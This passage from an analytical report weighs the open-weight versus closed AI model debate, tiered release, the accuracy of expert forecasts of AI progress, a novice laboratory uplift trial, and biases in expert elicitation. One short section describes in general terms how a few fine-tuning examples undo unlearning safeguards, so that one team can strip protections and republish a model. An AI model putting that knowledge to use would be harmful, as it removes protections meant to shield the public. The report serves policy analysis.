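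The clearest conflict is over the burden of proof. The letter's signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, so a model could fail before it had hurt anyone. He described testing as close to a consensus, citing the Trump administration and recent industry proposals, but the letter does not endorse a testing requirement. He also conceded that testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's cooperation.

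Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they are a reason to check the arguments carefully.

A company's signature is also weak evidence of what its staff think. Fortune (2026) reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI made clear, without saying so directly, that he did not support a ban. In a separate letter published on 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Amodei, asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The two letters express quite different levels of worry, though someone could consistently support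 both.

### The case against publishing weights

The irreversibility argument is strongest when combined with the weakness of safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the effects of the best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Most users don't need the skill to do this, because one capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the altered model for everyone else.

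*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) concludes that releasing the weights of a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible. This is hard to dispute if the model really has that capability. Most of the disagreement is about how to tell whether a model has it, and about models that would help somewhat in creating such weapons.

The best technical defence for open-weight models is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less for an attacker to recover. Bengio and colleagues report that this can protect against harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added later, though it may also weaken useful abilities. But an attacker can still give the model dangerous documents to work from.

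### The case for publishing weights

The most direct safety benefit of open weights is outside scrutiny, because researchers who have the weights can check a developer's claims. Defenders can adapt an open model to their own systems and keep using it if a supplier withdraws access. Open weights also lower prices through competition and let communities adapt models to languages that large companies neglect.

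Closed models are not perfectly safe either, since thieves could copy their weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of this as of December 2025, but doubted that current data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

Seger thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. This may be the hardest argument for critics to answer, because a closed model could pass every safety test and still leave one company with too much influence over the economy or the state. Open weights are only a partial remedy, however. They spread the use of a finished model, but the few organisations that can afford to train the next one still decide what it will be like. James Landay, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026),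 thinks the debate is framed the wrong way, and the article calls for truly open-source models.

### What evidence could settle

How soon rivals will match a closed model is a factual question, and testers are already measuring the gap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that recent open models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap also depends on the skill. Kimi K3's general performance shocked the industry, but The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found it well behind the leading US models at offensive cyber tasks.

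The gap limits what one developer can achieve by withholding weights. In the earlier example, publishing a model would add 2 successful attacks a year. If a rival will publish an equivalent in five months, withholding the weights prevents about 0.8 attacks (2 × 5/12). But if every developer reasons this way, the weights may come out sooner than if all of them had waited. A coordinated delay could therefore prevent more harm than a single developer would calculate.

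Evidence could also show whether outside researchers find flaws in open models faster than attackers exploit them, and whether safeguards survive determined attempts to remove them. Researchers need to assess the balance between attack and defence separately for cybersecurity and biology, because a software company can sometimes release a patch within hours, while developing a vaccine takes much longer.

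### What turns on values

Even people who accepted the same estimate of the added risk could disagree about whether cheaper research and less concentrated power justify it. They could also disagree about who should bear the harm from a mistake while the tests are inconclusive. Letting the developer publish the weights puts the public at risk, while preventing publication could deprive other people of the benefits.

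Experts also disagree about how open weights affect national interests. Amodei mainly fears that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful models, and he considers that danger the same whether or not the weights are open. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should build safer open models of its own because it would otherwise leave the field to China. China's leaders have not settled on a position either. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in the same speech.

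Surveys of researchers are of limited use in showing where experts agree about open weights. A 2025 poll on the website YouCongress asked whether to ban future open-source models that people could use to make weapons of mass destruction. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that AI experts were split. Since the models in the question are dangerous by definition, the experts may have disagreed more about whether a ban is the right remedy than about the risk. The result is also weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think, unless the experts who answered were a representative sample.

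*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, found that most supported openly sharing all aspects of research. 59 per cent also supported "pre-publication review" for "work that has some chance of adverse impact", so many respondents must have favoured openness with exceptions. But the survey predates today's models, and it asked about publishing research rather than releasing model weights.

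### Is "neither fully open nor fully closed" a real agreement?

The phrase rules out both banning open models as a category and promising to publish every model regardless of test results. Agreement against a categorical ban had practical value in July 2026, when a partial ban seemed possible. Agreement against promising to publish every model is less certain, because the industry letter rejects prohibition but never states that some models should stay closed.

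Agreement that some models are too dangerous to publish does little to settle what to do about models of intermediate risk, which are the ones people argue about. Four people might all agree with that statement but refuse publication at different thresholds, when a model added more than a 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 5 per cent chance of a major attack within a year. All four would publish a model that added 0.001 per cent and withhold one that added 10 per cent. At 0.5 per cent they would split two against two, even though they accept the same risk estimate.

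Proposals for tiered release try to fill this gap. Özcan and colleagues would release models more openly the safer they are shown to be, in some cases letting only vetted researchers download them. They concede that some future models may not fit any safe tier, leaving most of the world without access to them. In November 2026 Tse and colleagues proposed three zones. Developers would publish "green" models in full, restrict or stage the release of "yellow" ones, and suspend the release of "red" ones. Z.AI, which publishes open models, helped write the framework, which would sometimes require it to withhold them.

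Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 shows that tiered access can leave much disagreement unresolved. Citing dual-use risks, the company first gave the model to vetted security partners, then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as an example of staged release. According to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic argued in late September that the published model posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* comments that the episode "lent both sides credibility". The delay showed that an open-weight developer took the danger seriously, but anyone could still get the model once the weights were published.

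The two companies could both endorse staged release and still disagree about whether the last stage should have happened. The November framework might not have resolved this, because it asks developers to reach a "holistic judgment" from four factors: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could cope. Two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. A firmer agreement on tiered release would require them to name the tests and the failing scores before either knew the results.

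## How accurate have the experts' forecasts been?

A release rule that names a test and a failing score depends on forecasts of when models will reach that score and how much harm people could do with a model that reaches it. Researchers can now check some forecasts of both kinds. Experts mostly expected AI to reach high scores later than it did. They also expected AI to help novices in a laboratory more than it did, at least with the models of mid-2025.

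### A virology test passed years early

The experts and superforecasters who estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic also forecast when AI would acquire the abilities in their scenarios. Most expected AI to match the top team on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting, only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute thinks AI has probably also acquired a second ability from the survey, giving strong answers to long-form questions about biological threats.

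The superforecasters predicted these dates no more accurately than the experts did. Neither group was chosen for its knowledge of AI, which may partly explain their errors, but people who follow AI closely have also forecast slower progress than occurred.

### Forecasts of other test scores

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI went on to achieve.

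| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better, though not well. The four mistakes are linked, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have got all four wrong. Forecasters sometimes overestimate technological progress too. In the same tournament, the experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the real price was $7.50.

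Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, which is a good argument for asking a panel instead of one adviser.

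The institute now also surveys a standing panel. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure within weeks of the survey closing, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A comment under the article notes that the model solved 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them. With so few problems, luck could have affected the score.

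In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd had been more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and predicted that AI would score 32 per cent by the end of 2026. It reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

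In Todd's scoring, superforecasters and the public were the least accurate. AI experts were closer but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The scoring was informal, and Todd chose the forecasts and graded some of his own, but experts also did better than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds none.

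One of Todd's explanations is that people add where they should multiply. If scores double each year, they take as long to rise from 2 to 4 per cent as from 10 to 20. Someone who instead adds two points a year will forecast a rise from 10 to 12 per cent when the trend points to 20.

One-year forecasts have sometimes been accurate. Epoch AI checked a survey about 2025 in which the median forecast for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7 per cent. On Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that SaferAI used in its risk estimates, the median forecast was 20 points too low. This was the largest error in the survey, and Cybench is more relevant than mathematics to decisions about dangerous capabilities.

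### The Active Site trial

A model's test score doesn't show what people can do with it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that o3 had outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions, but that it was unclear whether a novice could use such knowledge in the laboratory.

Active Site, a non-profit, tested this in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so the trial was closer to unrestricted access than to an ordinary chat website.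 Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no instruction beyond safety and a short course on using language models. Earlier laboratory studies, such as the Los Alamos pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), were far smaller.

The main measure was the share of people who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together these tasks model much of the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant.

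Before the trial's results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The table gives the median forecasts and the success rates the trial's designers assumed when deciding how many people to recruit. The last column divides the success rate with language models by the rate without them.

| | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
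|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial designers | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. With so few successes, the true internet-only rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 15 per cent, so the overall forecast of 12 per cent may not have been wrong. For the group with language models, the plausible range is about 1 to 13 per cent, and the forecast of 27 per cent is far above it.

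Superforecasters came closest to the success rates with and without AI, and virologists were furthest away. But the virologists' medians imply the smallest ratio between the two rates, which measures what the AI added, of any set of forecasts. The virologists mainly erred in expecting novices to do well in a laboratory with or without AI. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it was to learn. The added effect matters more than the starting level for a decision about access, so the superforecasters were not clearly the most accurate group.

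The differences between the groups could also be due to chance, since none was statistically significant. The closest to significance was the virologists' higher forecast for the group with language models (p = 0.065). When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled their forecasters, the same ranking appeared in more than 75 per cent of the samples. They call the ranking robust, which seems too strong because it may not have held in nearly a quarter of the samples.

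### What the trial could not rule out

The trial is weak evidence that language models gave no help. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' 2.3. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36 per cent of the time, because so few people in either group finished.

Other results point to modest help, so the forecasters were probably right that AI would help but wrong about how much. In the cell culture task, 69 per cent of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The group with language models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a positive trend that was not statistically significant.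 After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together and estimated that language models raised success on a typical task of this kind 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial also tested models that are now well over a year old. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks, looking at a planning step in the DNA task that needs only a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the language-model group as getting this step right, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had started their last attempt with a plan that could work. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21 per cent of 56 but 41 per cent of 29, so much of the failure that looked like poor laboratory skill may have been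 due to bad advice. The 29 may also have been better at laboratory work than the rest, in which case 41 per cent overestimates how often the others would have succeeded with a workable plan.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. They expect that future trials could find a larger effect. As of November 2026, no published trial appears to have repeated the novice laboratory tasks with newer models. The effect is already large on computer tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study of eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

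### Why high scores helped novices so little

Specialists usually write the test questions, using technical language and including all the relevant details. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, work out what to ask, and recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that these demands explain much of the gap. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

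The two forecasting errors came from separate surveys, so the same people may not have been both too cautious about scores and too alarmed about their effects. A simple explanation that fits both errors is that superforecasters tend to expect less change than experts do. This tendency made their forecasts less accurate on benchmarks, where scores rose quickly, but more accurate on the laboratory trial, where little changed. A government can't know beforehand which kind of question it is asking, so it has reason to consult both groups.

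### How each error would mislead an access rule

Suppose that in early 2025 an agency decided to require vetted access for any model that matched the best virology team. If it had trusted the experts' dates, it would have planned to have staff, vetting procedures and legal powers ready by about 2030. The first such model would have arrived five years before the agency was ready to vet users.

A second agency might trust the forecasts of the laboratory trial, which imply that unrestricted access would let about 15 more novices in every 100 complete the core tasks (27 minus 12). The trial's statistical model puts the ratio for the three tasks together at 1.32, which means about 2 more in every 100. The agency would then overestimate the benefit of restricting novices' access to those models about sevenfold, and might accept large setbacks to research as a result. The uncertainty is wide, and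 the true figure could be near 9 in 100, which is still well short of 15.

Correcting only one of the errors can be worse than correcting neither. A panel might put the chance of AI passing a test by next year at 10 per cent and estimate that a pass would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic. Its expected added risk is then 0.12 points. If AI has already passed, but a pass adds only 0.12 points, the panel's total is right by luck. An official who learns about the pass but keeps the panel's estimate of its effect will put the added risk at 1.2 points, which is ten times too high.

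After o3 matched the top virologists, an official could have taken the biosecurity panel's estimate for that case, 1.5 per cent a year, as the current risk. But the 77 forecasters in the later survey, who answered after o3's result was public, gave a median of 0.3 per cent, no higher than the biosecurity panel's baseline. The two groups had different members, so their estimates don't contradict each other, but the gap suggests that forecasters found a model matching the virologists less alarming once it had happened.

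The opposite mistake is to treat the trial as proof that inexperience keeps people safe. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn biosecurity professionals against relying on it. The trial tested novices using 2025 models over eight weeks. Its results support a looser rule for novices using those models, but provide little evidence about trained biologists or later models.

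### How forecasters changed their minds

Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues showed the forecasters the trial's results and one another's forecasts, then asked them again how likely a human-caused outbreak was in 2028. Of the 65 who answered, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. A small change is reasonable, since novices' laboratory skill is only one of several factors in the risk. Even if a 2026 repeat of the trial found 25 per cent success with language models and 5 per cent without, the forecasters said their median estimate would rise only to 0.7 per cent.

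The range of estimates also narrowed considerably. Parry and colleagues present this as growing consensus, but the forecasters saw the results and the other forecasts at the same time, so the survey doesn't show whether they were learning or conforming. In one of RAND's early Delphi tests, answers converged about as much without any feedback.

Nearly three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them, which is some evidence of learning. If people had only been moving towards the middle, the two numbers should have been roughly equal. The evidence isn't conclusive, because someone at 1 per cent may feel more pressure to move than someone at 0.005 per cent. Learning could also explain why the estimates moved closer together, since people who feared an outbreak because they expected AI to turn novices into virologists had more to revise than people who never believed it would.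 Organisers could test whether people were learning or moving towards the middle by showing half the panel only the results and the other half only the forecasts.

The range of revised answers to one question looks too narrow. The forecasters estimated what success rate a repeat of the trial in 2026 would find with language models, and the middle half of them answered between 6 and 7.5 per cent, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. Their median for 2030 was 11 per cent. These figures are very close to the 5.2 per cent they had just been shown, although the models had improved a great deal since the trial. The panel had earlier overestimated the effect of AI and may now be underestimating its progress.

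### Why catastrophe forecasts can hardly be scored

The outbreak forecasts matter most for access, but events will provide little evidence of their accuracy. If one forecaster puts the yearly chance of an outbreak at 0.3 per cent and another at 1 per cent, a year without an outbreak favours the first by a factor of only 1.007 (99.7 per cent divided by 99 per cent). It would take about 330 such years in a row to favour the first by ten to one. It would take about 2,300 to distinguish equally well between 0.3 and 0.2 per cent, the size of the panel's revision. Both figures assume a constant risk, which nobody expects while AI is improving.

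An outbreak would be more informative, favouring a 1 per cent forecast over a 0.3 per cent one by about three to one, and over a 0.005 per cent one by 200 to one. But by then at least 100,000 people might be dead, and investigators might still disagree about whether a human had caused it.

Conditional forecasts are even harder to score. If a government requires closed weights, nobody will observe what would have happened without the rule, so experts' forecasts for that case can never be checked. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges.

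Performance weighting assumes that people who are accurate about things we can check are also right about things we can't. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters who were more accurate on short-term questions were not consistently more or less worried than the others about catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations between short-term accuracy and views on these risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

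The Active Site survey's results were similar over a shorter period. Parry and colleagues selected the 15 people who had best predicted the trial's results, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median estimate of the probability of an outbreak in 2028, made before they saw the results, was 0.18 per cent, a little below the whole panel's 0.3 per cent. The middle half of their estimates still ranged from 0.01 to 0.725 per cent. Selecting for accuracy would have reduced the disagreement from a factor of 200 to a factor of about 70, but nobody could tell whether it had made the estimate more accurate.

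## What distorts expert judgement, and which remedies help?

We will probably never know which forecast of a rare catastrophe was right, so readers have to judge such forecasts largely by how they were produced. Bias can enter when organisers choose the experts and write the questions, while the experts think alone or react to one another, and when somebody summarises the answers. Sackman covered nearly all of these stages in his 1974 critique of Delphi. He wanted governments and companies to stop using the method until experiments had validated it. That now seems too strict, but many of his complaints still apply, including to studies that use other methods.

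Most remedies have had little testing. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (2021), which combines a review with controlled experiments, reports that recommendations on almost every choice of method lack empirical evidence. Many standard precautions are therefore based on experience and common sense.

### Who gets asked

Sometimes there is nobody suitable to recruit. Morgan (2014) warns in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to research, and would use it only when the best research still leaves too little knowledge for a timely decision. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk based partly on that paper, Morgan adds that people can know a topic well without being able to predict it, especially when the outcome depends on human behaviour. A virologist may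 be good at predicting whether a novice's cell culture will survive but bad at predicting how many people will want to start an epidemic.

*The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) reviewed studies that compared experts with other people, and nearly all of them found little difference. In one, 25 housewives and 26 specialists gave very similar forecasts about communications services in the home. But similar answers don't show that the two groups were equally accurate. A 1971 experiment described in Gene Rowe and George Wright's *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* is more informative because the questions had known answers. Panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate from round to round on questions in their own fields, and less accurate on questions outside them. This is a reason to put each question only to experts in the relevant field, such as biologists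 for laboratory work and software testers for filters.

Self-selection and referral by colleagues both tend to produce panels of like-minded people, who make the same mistakes. Recruiting more of them helps very little. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of r, the error in the average of n experts has a variance r + (1 − r)/n times a single expert's. With r = 0.5, going from 10 experts to 100 lowers this figure only from 0.55 to 0.505. For ten experts with a correlation of 0.2, it would be 0.28. Two experiments that Rowe and Wright cite fit this pattern, since neither found a clear difference in accuracy between panels ranging in size from 3 to 11.

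The remedy is to recruit people who differ. Morgan tries to include experts from every major school of thought in a field rather than a representative sample, though this relies on the organisers' reading of the literature. There is some evidence that outsiders contribute different ideas. In a health-planning experiment that OBrien describes, experts produced better plans than consumers, but the consumers' plans were more innovative, and the experts found them unacceptable.

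Panels can also lack geographic range. About four in five of the MIT study's experts who gave a region were from Europe or North America. People elsewhere may depend more on models they can download and adapt to their own languages, so a Western panel could underestimate the harm of closing model weights. Researchers can't estimate the size of this effect from a panel with few members from other regions. Organisers can set recruitment targets by region so that they can at least compare answers across regions.

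Funders may influence which questions researchers ask, even if no expert changes an answer to please a funder. Google supported RUSI's workshops on the risks of giving outsiders access to models like Google's own. RUSI disclosed this support, which lets readers take Google's interest into account but doesn't remove it.

### How the question shapes the answer

A briefing can lead people to agree closely on a wrong number. Sackman describes a 1938 experiment in which Douglas McGregor asked people to forecast the membership of the US Communist Party.

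| What McGregor told them | Middle half of the forecasts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,000 to 1,000,000 |
| The true figures for the past five years | 33,000 to 38,000 |
| The same figures multiplied by five | 160,000 to 180,000 |

The people who got false figures agreed almost as closely as those who got true ones. They had no reason to distrust the figures, but anyone who took their agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been wrong by a factor of five. In the malware study described earlier, every expert also started from the same 25 per cent baseline. Even when people know that a starting number is doubtful, they tend to adjust too little from it, which psychologists call anchoring. Organisers can collect private estimates before they reveal any baseline, or measure the effect by giving each half of the panel a different baseline, much as McGregor did.

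Vague words cause a different problem. Morgan reports that when members of a scientific committee advising the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on such words, the lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by a factor of about 10,000. Asking for numbers fixes this, but a numerical answer is still hard to interpret if the event is vague. Sackman compared many Delphi questions to inkblots, because each respondent imagines a different future and then gives it a date. He also timed himself as a panellist in one study and completed 207 questions in 65 minutes, or 19 seconds each. He recommended a detailed scenario for every question, which would leave room for far fewer questions and would probably be better for that reason.

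People also agree with general principles more readily than with their applications. Rowe and Wright cite a 1940 survey in which 96 per cent of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22 per cent would let "radicals" hold meetings. The loaded word "radicals" probably explains part of the gap. Asking experts whether they support "managed access" without saying who would lose access could exaggerate agreement in the same way.

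For bundled measures, such as the epidemic panel's package of safeguards, the obvious remedy is to ask about each measure separately. Rowe and Wright say it is unresolved whether splitting a complex estimate makes it more accurate, but splitting a bundle does show which measure the experts are judging.

When a survey leaves out an option, people have to give answers they don't hold. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, the experts complained that they could tick "very low confidence" but not "I don't know" or "out of my expertise". They also thought that misunderstood questions might have affected the results. In the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel on AI, the slowest of three scenarios for 2030 already included household robots that load dishwashers in some homes, so anyone who expected AI to stagnate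 had to choose that scenario. Stagnation now looks very unlikely, but the survey couldn't show how many experts expected it in 2025. Testing the questions on a few people beforehand would catch many such gaps with little effort.

### Overconfidence and vivid cases

Most people give ranges that are too narrow when they estimate uncertain quantities. Morgan summarises 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions and finds overconfidence throughout. People's ranges should have missed only 2 per cent of the true answers, but they missed more. Even physicists published an uncertainty range for the speed of light that, for more than two decades, did not include the value now accepted.

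Morgan, like the IDEA protocol, asks experts for the extremes before the best guess, and also presses them on those extremes. In one example, a colleague says the drive to the airport takes at most 45 minutes. When asked whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute trip that ended in a missed flight, and raises the maximum to 65. An interviewer could similarly ask a security specialist whether any past attack had succeeded faster than the specialist's "fastest plausible" time.

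Asking for frequencies instead of single probabilities has better experimental support. Rowe and Wright describe a 1991 study in which students were overconfident about each answer they gave but accurate when they estimated how many they had got right. A question about malware could therefore ask how many of 100 similar criminal groups would succeed. Frequency questions work less well for a first-of-its-kind catastrophe, because there is no obvious group of similar cases to count.

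Discussion may also make experts less certain. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks* (2017) reports this effect in a study of New Zealand bays. Greater uncertainty is an improvement if the experts were overconfident at the start, but checking that requires questions with known answers.

Vivid cases distort estimates because people judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. An expert who has just read about an AI-assisted hack may overestimate how common such hacks are. Specific details can also lead people to neglect statistics. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people guessed a student's subject from a short personality sketch and tended to ignore how many students took each subject. To help experts consider the wider evidence, Morgan often brings a junior colleague who has recently reviewed the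 literature and can mention studies the expert has left out. Sometimes the expert has forgotten the study, but more often they know of it and have a reason to discount it. This is a sensible habit, though Morgan bases it on experience rather than a controlled test.

### How panels change their members' minds

Sackman thought Delphi feedback manufactured agreement. He compared it to an experiment by Muzafer Sherif, published in 1936, in which people sat in a dark room and watched a fixed point of light that seemed to move. Their estimates of the movement differed widely when they judged alone, but converged within about three sessions when they heard one another's estimates in groups of two or three. Sackman also suspected that Delphi holdouts gave in to spare everyone another round.

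The comparison is a little unfair, since people in a dark room have no evidence of their own to defend. But an experiment that Rowe and Wright published in 1996 supports part of the complaint. Some participants just answered again, some first saw the group's averages, and some first saw other people's reasons without the averages. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often, but their accuracy improved the most. The other two groups made bigger changes, but these did not tend to improve accuracy. Rowe and Wright therefore recommend circulating every panellist's reasons along with the average, because people who give similar numbers may have different grounds for them.

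According to OBrien, Olaf Helmer, one of Delphi's inventors, called Sackman's report a "singularly vituperative attack" based almost entirely on misconceptions, and a journal devoted a whole issue to responses in 1975. Helmer did accept that Delphi was open to many other criticisms and needed more research. OBrien concluded in 1978 that Delphi's validity had still not been established.

The later evidence is more favourable. In Rowe and Wright's count, Delphi panels were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one, also with two ties. However, only five of the 12 studies favouring Delphi over averaging found a statistically significant improvement, and two of those five may have used the same data. Armstrong (1999) also complained that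 few studies had tested Delphi's accuracy and that many of these omitted important conditions. The evidence is good enough to justify choosing Delphi over an ordinary meeting, but not to justify trusting an estimate just because a Delphi panel produced it.

Anonymity is the usual remedy for the influence of high-status members, and the five-to-one result is some evidence that it works. Sackman objected that one well-known comparison had handicapped the face-to-face groups by giving them no chair and a fixed time for each topic. Of six studies comparing Delphi with a method in which people talk openly but make their final estimates alone, two favoured the open method, one favoured Delphi, and three found no notable difference. Keeping final estimates private may therefore matter more than hiding who said what.

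Dropout can produce agreement without changing anyone's mind. Dissenters have more reason to leave if the organisers ask only people far from the median to justify their answers, because disagreeing then takes more work. Rowe and Wright note that nobody knows whether the people who leave are the worst forecasters or just the busiest. They suggest about three rounds, since more rounds drive more people away. Organisers can compare the first-round answers of those who left with the answers of those who stayed to see whether the final agreement depends on who remained.

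### Medians that hide two camps

Suppose six of 11 experts put the yearly risk from a release at 0.1 per cent and the other five put it at 10 per cent. The median is 0.1 per cent, but it would rise to 10 per cent if one of the six joined the other five. A minister who saw only the median would not know that the panel was almost evenly divided.

Disagreement on this scale is common. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel. Differences between experts made up roughly half of the total variation, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize mathematics problems by 2040. But a quarter of the experts gave at least 81 per cent, and another quarter gave 30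 per cent or less.

Publishing the individual estimates alongside the median makes such splits visible. Morgan generally prefers not to combine the estimates, because an average may represent nobody's view if the experts have different theories of how something works.

### A misreported 23 per cent

Summaries can also go wrong when their writers lose track of what the survey asked. In the original version of their report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance that AI progress by 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best match at the end of 2030. Critics pointed out the difference in November 2025.

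Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the expert expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, 10 per cent. These beliefs give three different numbers: a 20 per cent probability of rapid progress, an average expected share of 26 per cent (0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10), and a most likely share of 10 per cent. The survey's scoring rule rewarded the average, but few respondents are likely to have calculated it, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

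The institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expected 23 per cent of panellists to choose "rapid". The sentence is now accurate, but readers still can't know which question the respondents thought they were answering. The institute had a reasonable motive for the odd wording, since people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. It also pointed out that its main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. One critic suggested also asking for the plain probability, which would add one question and show whether respondents had confused it with the vote share.

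Good Judgment made a similar complaint in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), accusing the institute of leaving important qualifications out of a blog post about when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but anyone can check the complaint by comparing the post with the full report.

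### Reasons that experts cannot share

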